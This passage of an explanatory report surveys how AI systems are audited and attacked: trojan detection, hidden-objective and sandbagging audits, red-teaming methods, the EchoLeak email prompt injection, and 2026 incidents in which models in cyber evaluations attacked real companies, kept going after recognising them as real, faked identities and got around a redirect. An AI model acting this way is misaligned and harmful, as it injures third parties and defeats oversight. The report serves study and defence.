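| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 |

The method got worse as models grew, probably because a large network can spread a trojan's effect over many tiny changes. Trigger inversion held up better, but it takes far more computing because it works backwards from the model to search for an input that consistently makes the model misbehave. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach.

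A buyer can't read a miss rate off these scores, because it depends on how suspicious a model must look before she rejects it. A stricter threshold catches more trojans but also rejects more clean models. Half the test models contained trojans, which is surely a far larger share than on the open market. Suppose a detector catches 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a trojan, the detector will raise about 50 false alarms for each trojan it catches.

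The teams had also developed their detectors on trojans from the same source as those in the test. Reese and colleagues found that the detectors easily overfitted to the details of a round and were very sensitive to how the evaluators had trained the models. Adapting a method from images to language took substantial work. In both rounds that the evaluators studied, a combination of several teams' detectors did better than any individual team's detector. Combining tools had also helped Casper and colleagues' volunteers.

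The evidence on large language models is thin. The two detection rounds devoted to them had only 24 and 147 models, including the practice ones. Reese and colleagues consider trojan detection in these models unsolved because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Detection has succeeded in other kinds of models, but only against trojans that nobody had protected with the cryptographic constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

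### Finding a language model's hidden aims

Unlike a trojan, which acts only when its trigger appears, a hidden objective can influence many ordinary answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test of whether people can find such an objective. In that test, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

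That is encouraging, but all four teams studied the same model with the same objective, so the result is little evidence of how often they would find a different objective. The exercise also included no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms. The same people cannot repeat it because they now know the answer.

Bricken and colleagues (2025) avoided the last problem by replacing the human teams with automated agents, which are language models that plan their own work and use tools. These agents can start over as often as the researchers like. But at that stage they were still investigating the model that Marks and colleagues had built.

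AuditBench extends the approach to 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations that display it or on fictional documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which makes four models per behaviour.

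The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could chat with the suspect model and set its standing instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each suspect model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 times per set.

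| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The suspect continues plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The suspect writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The investigator supplies the first words of the suspect's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies records of conversations held by a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
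| Honesty steering | Adjusts the suspect's internal state towards honest answers | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool, then, the agent missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs.

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. It accounted for most of the improvement, since the same three tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0% without it, no better than plain chat. The agent often failed to use the tools it had, and never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

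A model with a behaviour called "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. User sampling, which makes the model write the users' side of conversations, repeatedly produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different laboratories. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on the other, both with the weaker training against confession.

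Petri's records changed which behaviours the agent found. The agent recognised a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the records, up from 17 without them. But it identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

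The scoring was generous, with no penalty for nine wrong guesses out of ten. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and the agent was told to find one. Researchers can therefore use AuditBench to compare miss rates between tools, but not to measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. The bank would waste a lot of work on a report with ten suspicions, nine of them false.

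### What looking inside the model added

Several of the AuditBench tools use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. These are hard to interpret directly because each number usually plays a part in representing many different ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate those ideas. It learns to represent each set of activations as a combination of "features" from a large dictionary, and to reconstruct the original numbers from those features. It is called "sparse" because it uses only a few features at a time. If a feature is active mainly in text about regulation, a person or another model can label it "regulation", and an investigator can look for it without knowing what to ask the model being audited.

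On one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But prefilling and text completion with a helper each reached 15 of 16. Overall, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Finding a relevant feature doesn't guarantee that the agent will diagnose the fault. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are closely related to the fault, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating.

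On average, five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points compared with chatting alone. Honesty steering was the most harmful tool because it often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

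In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues looked for a trojan feature in a question-answering model with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". They compared the features active in passages with that word, passages with the harmless word "talkative", and passages with neither. The trojaned model differed from a clean one, but it also differed on harmless text, so they couldn't attribute any feature to the trojan. They add that an autoencoder trained with more knowledge of the behaviour might still find such a feature.

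Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, worked much better. For trojans in 40 language models, the best probe typically distinguished text that set off the trojan from other text with an AUC of 0.993. But training such a probe required examples of the trojan in action, which meant already knowing the trigger. A probe like this could guard a system against a known trojan, but an investigator who doesn't know the trigger couldn't build one.

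On this evidence, interpretability tools can suggest where to look for an unknown fault, but good black-box questioning has found more so far. These results don't settle the wider argument over black-box access, partly because tools such as prefilling need more control than a customer has in a chat window.

### Models that hold back on purpose

Developers and governments test whether a model has dangerous abilities before deciding how closely to guard it. A model could defeat these tests by deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic to see whether investigators could catch such a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which used models named after trees.

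A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not. The password let the organisers confirm that the sandbagging models still had the ability being tested, and the rules required such models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with it.

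A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours and received the models, their test results and a smaller model known to be honest. It couldn't compare the five models with one another, since a real evaluator would usually have only one. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each honest model was. It also had to give evidence the referee could follow.

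The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. It correctly suspected Oak, but it was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. It put the probability for Cedar, which was sandbagging, at only 25%, and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The blue team had relied mostly on reading the models' answers and on prompts meant to draw out better performance. These methods had mostly worked in a trial game with simpler models, although the team missed one sandbagger there too. In the final game, the red team had made the deliberate mistakes hard to distinguish from honest ones. It had also given some models harmless oddities that looked suspicious, such as switching languages partway through their reasoning. Probes trained to detect deception flagged a sandbagger but also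 raised false alarms, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. When the team trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, Cedar's scores jumped, and the team became 96% confident that it was sandbagging. The team also cleared one honest model. But the team's suspicion of Oak fell to 49%, because it ran out of time before retraining Oak on the computer security exercise where Oak was holding back. The team's final score was two out of five.

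Taylor and colleagues later found that retraining on that exercise would probably have exposed Oak. But they warn that a method's success once the answer is known is weak evidence that a blinded team would have succeeded.

Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models as well, so a jump in scores doesn't prove sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do can still retrain every model briefly before testing it and take the higher score, which Taylor and colleagues recommend for now.

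The researchers decline to estimate a detection rate from ten models and one blue team. The contest is more useful as a warning about false alarms. The blue team was ready to suspect nearly everything, so it would have seemed skilled if it had faced only sandbaggers.

### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Casper and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. Planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response, so real debugging may be much harder than their benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar worry about AuditBench, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal state, while a fault that develops throughout training may be spread more widely.

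TrojAI's evaluators came closest to testing this. In most of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models looked trojaned to at least half the teams. The evaluators wondered whether these models had natural weaknesses that behaved like trojans, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. So in a round on traffic signs, they searched both clean and trojaned models for small patches that would make the model misread a sign.

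Reese and colleagues found such patches for both clean and trojaned models. On trojaned models, the search often rediscovered the planted trigger. Among the most effective small patches for signs that had a trigger, 73% changed the model's answer in the same way as the trigger. Clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable when the rediscovered triggers were excluded. They concluded that the natural weaknesses were real but less severe than the planted triggers, which worked almost every time.

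If planted trojans are easy to find because they are strong, weaker ones should be harder to find. The evaluators tested this on models they had left out of the official rounds because the trojans didn't work reliably enough. In a question-answering round, the detectors did almost as well on these models, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. In a language model round, the four best teams had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test, which admitted a trojaned model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On models with weaker trojans, their results varied widely and at worst were roughly as good as guessing. That comparison used only 12 models, but it is a reason to distrust the perfect scores.

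A trigger's strength only partly explains how well people recognised it. In the image competition, people recognised the fork, sandwich and donut triggers more than three quarters of the time, although those triggers fooled the model less than half the time. The texture triggers fooled it at least 82% of the time, but people did no better than chance at recognising them.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. A model that came to sandbag on its own might reason about it in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, where an investigator could read it. But their models may also have been too easy to catch in one way, because a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist the retraining that exposed Cedar.

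AuditBench shows that auditing success depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviours. With the same 14 behaviours, average success across the tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with stronger training of that kind. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours in the first group, but no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the second. An auditor who quotes a miss rate should therefore say how the researchers planted the faults, and a buyer should distrust a tool tested on only one kind of planting.

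None of these experiments scored the same investigators on both planted and natural faults, because researchers have no definitive list of a model's natural faults to score against. They could partly address this by giving investigators an old version of a model in which users later discovered a serious fault, as long as the investigators hadn't heard about it. This would still leave out faults that nobody has ever found.

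## Offensive tests of working systems

An attacker who tests the assistant that the bank's customers use can't say what share of its faults she has missed, because nobody planted them and the total is unknown. But critics can't dismiss the faults she finds as artificial.

### How an engagement runs

The bank first authorises the test in writing, since breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive. The document lists the systems the attacker may access, the dates, the accounts she may use, and someone at the bank who can stop the test at any hour. The bank can give permission only for what it controls, so if it rents the model, the supplier may have to agree as well. Real payees have not agreed to have their payments diverted, so the bank gives her a copy of the assistant with invented customers and payees, whose accounts all belong to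 the bank.

The attacker and the bank then agree on a threat model. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft's AI red team records the system under test, the person the tester imitates, the techniques, the weakness they exploit, and the resulting harm. They recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For the bank, the harm might be a customer's money ending up in a stranger's account, and the cause might be a doctored invoice or an altered payee record. The tester can also imitate someone who isn't hostile. Microsoft's testers have played chatbot users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one.

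Testers can also narrow the search by considering the model's abilities. Larger models can often read base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters, and may follow harmful instructions written in it. A small model that can't read base64 can't follow those instructions, so Bullwinkel and colleagues think testing it with them would probably waste resources.

The attacker can search by hand, writing an invoice, seeing what the assistant does with it and trying again. This is slow, but she can follow up anything odd. She can also have another language model write hundreds of variants while a program scores the results. Microsoft's team built an open-source tool called PyRIT for this kind of work. Scoring is easy at the bank because the payment log shows where the money went. It is harder when the failure is a piece of text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model could judge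 simple matters, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but they needed human specialists for subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity. If the attacker has the model's weights, she can use optimisation to find which changes to the input would do the most damage.

One success may be luck, because the model's output is partly random. Suppose a tester tries each of 500 invoices once, and every invoice has a 1% chance of diverting a payment. About five will work and look like discoveries, though they are no better than the other 495. She therefore reruns each promising invoice, say 50 times, without counting the original success. If 17 of the 50 runs divert the payment, that invoice's true success rate is probably between 20% and 50%.

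The tester then rates the failure's severity, which depends on how much damage it does and how easily someone can cause it. Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scale from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on whether the attacker needs special privileges and whether the victim has to do anything. A failure that only someone in the IT department could cause would score lower than an equally damaging one that anyone with an email address could cause.

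Her report gives the exact invoice, the versions and settings, and the number of attempts and successes, so that the bank's engineers can reproduce the failure. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves repairs to the product teams. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want organisations to track each finding until someone has fixed it and verified that the fix doesn't introduce new problems. They warn that red teaming without this tracking is only for show.

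After the repair, the attacker runs the same invoice again many times. The 3/n bound applies because repeated runs of one fixed invoice are a fair sample of how the assistant responds to it. After 50 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%, and after 300 the limit falls to 1%. These runs test only that invoice, and the engineers may have blocked its wording without fixing the weakness, so she also has to try new attacks on the repaired version. Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 language models.

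### Why random tests miss small changes

Optimisation makes the biggest difference when a failure depends on many tiny changes at once. Suppose a classifier receives an input x, which is a list of n numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the correct label is y. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

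The limit ε keeps every number close to its original value, so that a person would see much the same picture.

A linear classifier shows how much the attacker can gain. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a label according to whether the total score is above or below zero. A change δ therefore moves the score by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. No term then cancels another, and the score rises by

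ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.1, each input contributes 0.001 and the score rises by 1.0. A picture that scored −0.4 now scores 0.6, so the classifier gives it the other label.

If a tester instead changes each input by 0.1 in a random direction, each input still contributes 0.001, but with a random sign, so most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the total is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Raising the score by 0.4 would take a total more than 12 times that size, and the chance of that is less than one in 10³⁴. The tester could run a billion random tests and expect no failures, although an attacker who knows the weights can produce one on the first attempt.

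The gap grows with the number of inputs, n. If all the weights are the same size, the worst-case change is proportional to n, while the typical random change is proportional to √n. The worst case is therefore about 3 times the typical change for 10 inputs, 32 times for 1,000, and nearly 390 times for a small colour photograph of 150,000 numbers.

If the linear classifier reports its exact score, an attacker doesn't need the weights. She can nudge each input in turn and see which way the score moves. After 1,001 queries, she knows the sign of every weight. A neural network has no fixed weight for each input, but an attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how a tiny change to each input would affect the loss at the current point. She takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient again and repeats, keeping every change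 within ε. This search may not find the worst possible change, so failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that the classifier is safe.

Attackers of commercial products seldom use gradients. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, gradient methods take a lot of computation and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. They found that basic techniques often work just as well, and sometimes better. They also cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping images or stretching a company's logo. Attackers choose these tricks because they know how such detectors work and what their victims will overlook.

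### What testers have found in products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. In one, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused illegal requests when they were typed, but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. In another, the testers connected a language model to ordinary speech software to build a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a scam victim.

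Some of the failures involved no attacker, or had little to do with the model. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. In a video-processing application, the team found an outdated component that let a malicious file reach internal parts of the service, a type of fault that security engineers knew about long before language models. In another operation, the team combined several weaknesses in one product to extract private user data.

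This is a company's account of its own work, with five case studies chosen by its red team. It is good evidence of what kinds of failure occur, but readers can't use it to estimate how often they occur.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest on the Gray Swan Arena, an online platform for attacking AI systems. Security researchers around the world competed for prize money by attacking agents that worked with simulated tools and had explicit policies to follow. They submitted more than 1.8 million attacks, and the agents frequently broke their policies, in areas including finance and health care. In one example, a user persuaded an assistant over several messages to open another patient's medical records. Many attacks that worked on one agent also worked on others, regardless of the model's size or capability, so an organization can't count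 on solving the problem by switching models.

The contest's agents handled simulated data, but Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an organisation's real emails and documents. In 2025, the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this data. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper named after the flaw, calls it a "zero-click" exploit because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The attacker sends an email containing instructions, and Copilot follows them when it retrieves the message. In a controlled demonstration, Copilot collected data from outside that email and put it into a request that the attacker could observe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers.

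The leak required an email that anyone could send, an assistant with access to private data, a model that followed instructions in text it retrieved, and a route for the data to leave. Testing the model alone would have revealed only one of these. Severity scores involve judgement. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), although both recorded that an attacker could use it over a network without any privileges or any action by the victim.

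*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak of this kind in Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. It also started with an email containing instructions, but the data left only if the victim clicked a link. Fixing that route didn't stop the later attack from using another. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise engineers to assume that a language model may produce any output if it receives untrusted input, and that it may reveal any private information in its input.

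### What a successful attack proves

A confirmed successful attack proves that the failure exists in the version and settings tested. It refutes a claim such as "the assistant never follows instructions hidden in invoices", however many other attacks have failed. It doesn't show whether a real attacker will find it.

Testers often summarise a campaign as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure they were looking for. Rates from different campaigns can be hard to compare because they depend heavily on how the testers count. If an attack has a 2% chance of working each time, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. Testers who count each attempt separately might therefore report 2%, while testers who count each set of 100 attempts as one trial might report 87% for the same weakness.

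Success rates also depend on which attacks are selected. The contest's organisers used its results to build a benchmark, with attacks that succeeded 100% of the time against the leading agents of the day. Because these attacks were already proven, that figure doesn't show how well a typical one of the 1.8 million submissions worked. Campaigns also differ in the attackers' skill, access and time, and in what counts as a failure. One tester of the bank's assistant might count any payment that it drafts to the wrong account, and another only those that leave the bank.

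A low rate can also reflect incompetence. Singapore AISI (2026), the country's AI safety institute, points out that an agent that fails its task may look safe because it leaks nothing. If the bank's assistant couldn't open invoices, it would never follow instructions hidden in them. The institute recommends measuring capability and safety separately and examining every step the agent took, since an agent may mishandle private data before giving a harmless final answer.

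The bank can reasonably compare two versions of its own assistant if the same attackers test both with the same time, access and definition of failure. It has no good reason to conclude that its assistant is safer than a competitor's because its own campaign found a 4% failure rate and the competitor's found 12%.

### Has red teaming become too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming in AI has narrowed from challenging the assumptions behind a plan to looking for flaws in finished models. They want a broader exercise that starts before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continues until the system is retired. It would involve policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field as well as technical staff. At the bank, such a team might ask why an invoice from a stranger should be able to start a payment, a question an attacker could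 overlook even after sending thousands of doctored invoices.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) examined recent cases and the research literature and found that it was still unclear what AI red teaming means or what role it should play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but think that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater".

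Narrow tests have the advantage of being repeatable. If a committee reviews the bank's assumptions in March and again in September and is less worried the second time, the assistant may have improved, or the committee may have new members. A tester who runs the same 200 invoices before and after a repair learns only whether the assistant handles those invoices better, but another tester can check the result.

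Bullwinkel and colleagues draw a similar distinction between red teaming and benchmarks. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models on the same data. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can reveal new kinds of harm, as well as risks that arise only in a particular setting. Testers can then turn these findings into benchmarks. Majumdar and colleagues themselves say that testers could structure and automate much of what is now called red teaming.

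The criticism applies to some red teams more than others. Microsoft's team already attacks whole applications, though it still mostly examines things that someone has built. The Copilot leak supports a wider view, because the danger came from the combination of parts. The bank would need that wider view, but it would also need repeated runs to show whether a repair worked.

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to look for anything an organisation has done, or neglected to do, that might make its system fail in use. In 2026, several testing organisations had reason to examine their own tests in the same way.

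### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers and governments also test whether a language model can carry out a cyberattack, usually by having it attack a simulated network in which the testers have hidden a piece of data. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of such a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which the model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in total (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

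Irregular, a security company, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. The three models involved behaved differently:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional name. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its reasoning text eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
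- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further into the company's infrastructure. Its reasoning text had noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
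- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the attacks. The testers could easily have missed them too, since a random check of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

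Irregular adds that its engineers had checked the fictional company's name but missed the real domain, which was not widely known. Models from several customers then attacked the site. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) says Irregular operated the environments behind disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and Irregular traces these disclosures to the same underlying problem. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that, in OpenAI's case, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a basic security flaw in a real website. The AI Incident Database's *AI evaluation organizations* page also lists a Google evaluation from May 2026 in which Gemini reportedly accessed protected systems at three real companies, though that entry relies on a single report.

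The companies have disagreed about how much to blame the models. Irregular believes the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model, because the site was easy to break into. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the model the right aims. It revised this in August and, as MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports, now identifies an operational security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. The later diagnosis fits the evidence better, because a misconfigured network explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it carried on after recognising that the company was real.

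The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It ran seven models a total of 122 times between 25 and 28 July to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

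In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Another agent left account credentials in public messages, and agents in later runs found and used them. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. EDRM points out that no model escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it ran. The agents went beyond the test's purpose through a connection the institute had given them.

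Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this doesn't estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. UK AISI had switched off safeguards that block cyberattacks, and some of the tasks were almost impossible. Out-Law adds that the institute hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents used accounts that others had left behind. UK AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution.

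Instructions might not have been enough to stop Mythos 5's attack in the institute's test. Anthropic published a review of the model's behaviour in October. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to take such destructive actions.

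Another case involved an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than how well it can hack. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents run by the testing company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The AI Incident Database adds that the agents had been given an impossible benchmark task. They tried to inject commands into the site's database and posed as employees to ask for information about the benchmark. In a later, unapproved test, agents got around a redirect meant to send them elsewhere and reached the live site again. Epoch reports that they accessed no private data.

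### Proposed rules for safe testing

The testing organisations' own reports agree on much of what should change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* summarises UK AISI's lessons. The main proposals are:

- **Internet access:** UK AISI wants evaluators to justify access for each test instead of granting it by default. Anthropic recommends checking every possible path to the internet before a test begins.
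- **Monitoring:** Both want someone or something to watch tests as they run, and UK AISI wants to block forbidden actions immediately. Irregular warns that existing security tools flag most of the attacks that a test permits, so evaluators need tools that take the test's rules into account.
- **Scope:** Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed the systems they could attack. Irregular plans to agree on each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers more carefully.
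- **Names:** Irregular wants to recheck fictional names before every run, because someone may register a matching domain after the test's designers have finished.
- **Design:** UK AISI wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and to limit what it can do in advance.

Anthropic also wants test environments, including those of outside suppliers, to meet the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. This is a substantial change. Testers remove a model's usual safeguards to measure everything it can do, so the environment has to provide the protection those safeguards would otherwise give.

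A clear statement of scope is useful and takes little effort to write, but the evidence from Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 suggests that it can't be the main protection. A firewall that allows connections only to listed addresses works whether or not the model treats its surroundings as real. The redirect in the Epoch case was also outside the model, but the agents got around it, so testers need to attack these barriers before relying on them.

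Tighter limits can make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a model cut off from it may look less dangerous than it is. Evaluators could reproduce some internet resources inside a closed network, but they would have to guess what an attacker might look for. Irregular plans to publish a white paper on standards for such tests. Anthropic and UK AISI both plan independent reviews by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

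Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting incidents after they happen will not be enough. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, and the company discovered them on 24 July.

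## Independent audits of deployed systems

An outcome audit measures how often a system goes wrong in ordinary use, and for whom, by comparing what it did in many real cases with what it should have done.

### The steps of an outcome audit

The bank's auditor begins with a claim that evidence could refute, such as "The assistant pays the right person the right amount at least 90% of the time, whether or not the customer writes fluent English." "The assistant is fair" would be too vague because it doesn't specify the task, the required success rate or the groups to compare.

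He then draws 1,100 requests from the bank's logs and finds the right answer for each. The logs record only what the assistant did, so two clerks read each request to decide what it meant and ring the customer if they disagree.

The auditor also has to choose an error measure. Counting wrong payments is enough for the payment system, but a system that raises alarms needs several measures, because one that always raises an alarm would catch every real case and also flag every harmless one. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the system catches, specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag, and positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are right.

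Suppose the assistant handles 950 of 1,000 requests correctly for customers who write fluent English (group A), and 70 of 100 for those who don't (group B). Its overall accuracy is 1,020 out of 1,100, or 92.7%, so the bank could report that it meets the 90% limit. But the error rate is 5% in group A and 30% in group B. Group B's errors lower the overall accuracy only slightly because ten of every eleven requests came from group A.

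With only 100 requests from group B, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 22% to 40%. Even the lower end is more than twice the claimed maximum of 10%. If the auditor had seen only ten such requests and three had failed, the interval would run from about 11% to 60%. The auditor should therefore sample small groups more heavily than their share of customers, and correct for this in the overall error rate. He can compare settings, such as the phone app and the website, in the same way.

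An auditor who finds a gap between groups still has to look for its cause. If many of group B's failed requests use a comma as the decimal sign, the auditor can rewrite them with a point and see whether the assistant gets them right. The auditor then publishes the claim, the sampling method, the counts and the bank's reply. After the repair, the auditor tests the assistant again with new requests, because the engineers may have fixed only the examples in the report.

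### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. None of the companies' documentation reported accuracy on existing tests of this task. The existing collections of test faces were also of little help, because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in the two they examined had lighter skin.

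They built their own collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru took gender from names, titles and appearance. They acknowledged that two categories don't capture gender fully, and the companies didn't explain whether their software was meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. In April and May 2017, the error rates were:

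| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Comparing only men with women, or only darker-skinned people with lighter-skinned people, would have missed much of this. Face++ had a 16.5% error rate on darker-skinned people overall, but it was more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

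It is safer to read these rates as the share of each group that the software mislabelled, because only then are the group figures consistent with the overall ones. Buolamwini and Gebru describe the rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them the share of "female" labels that were wrong.

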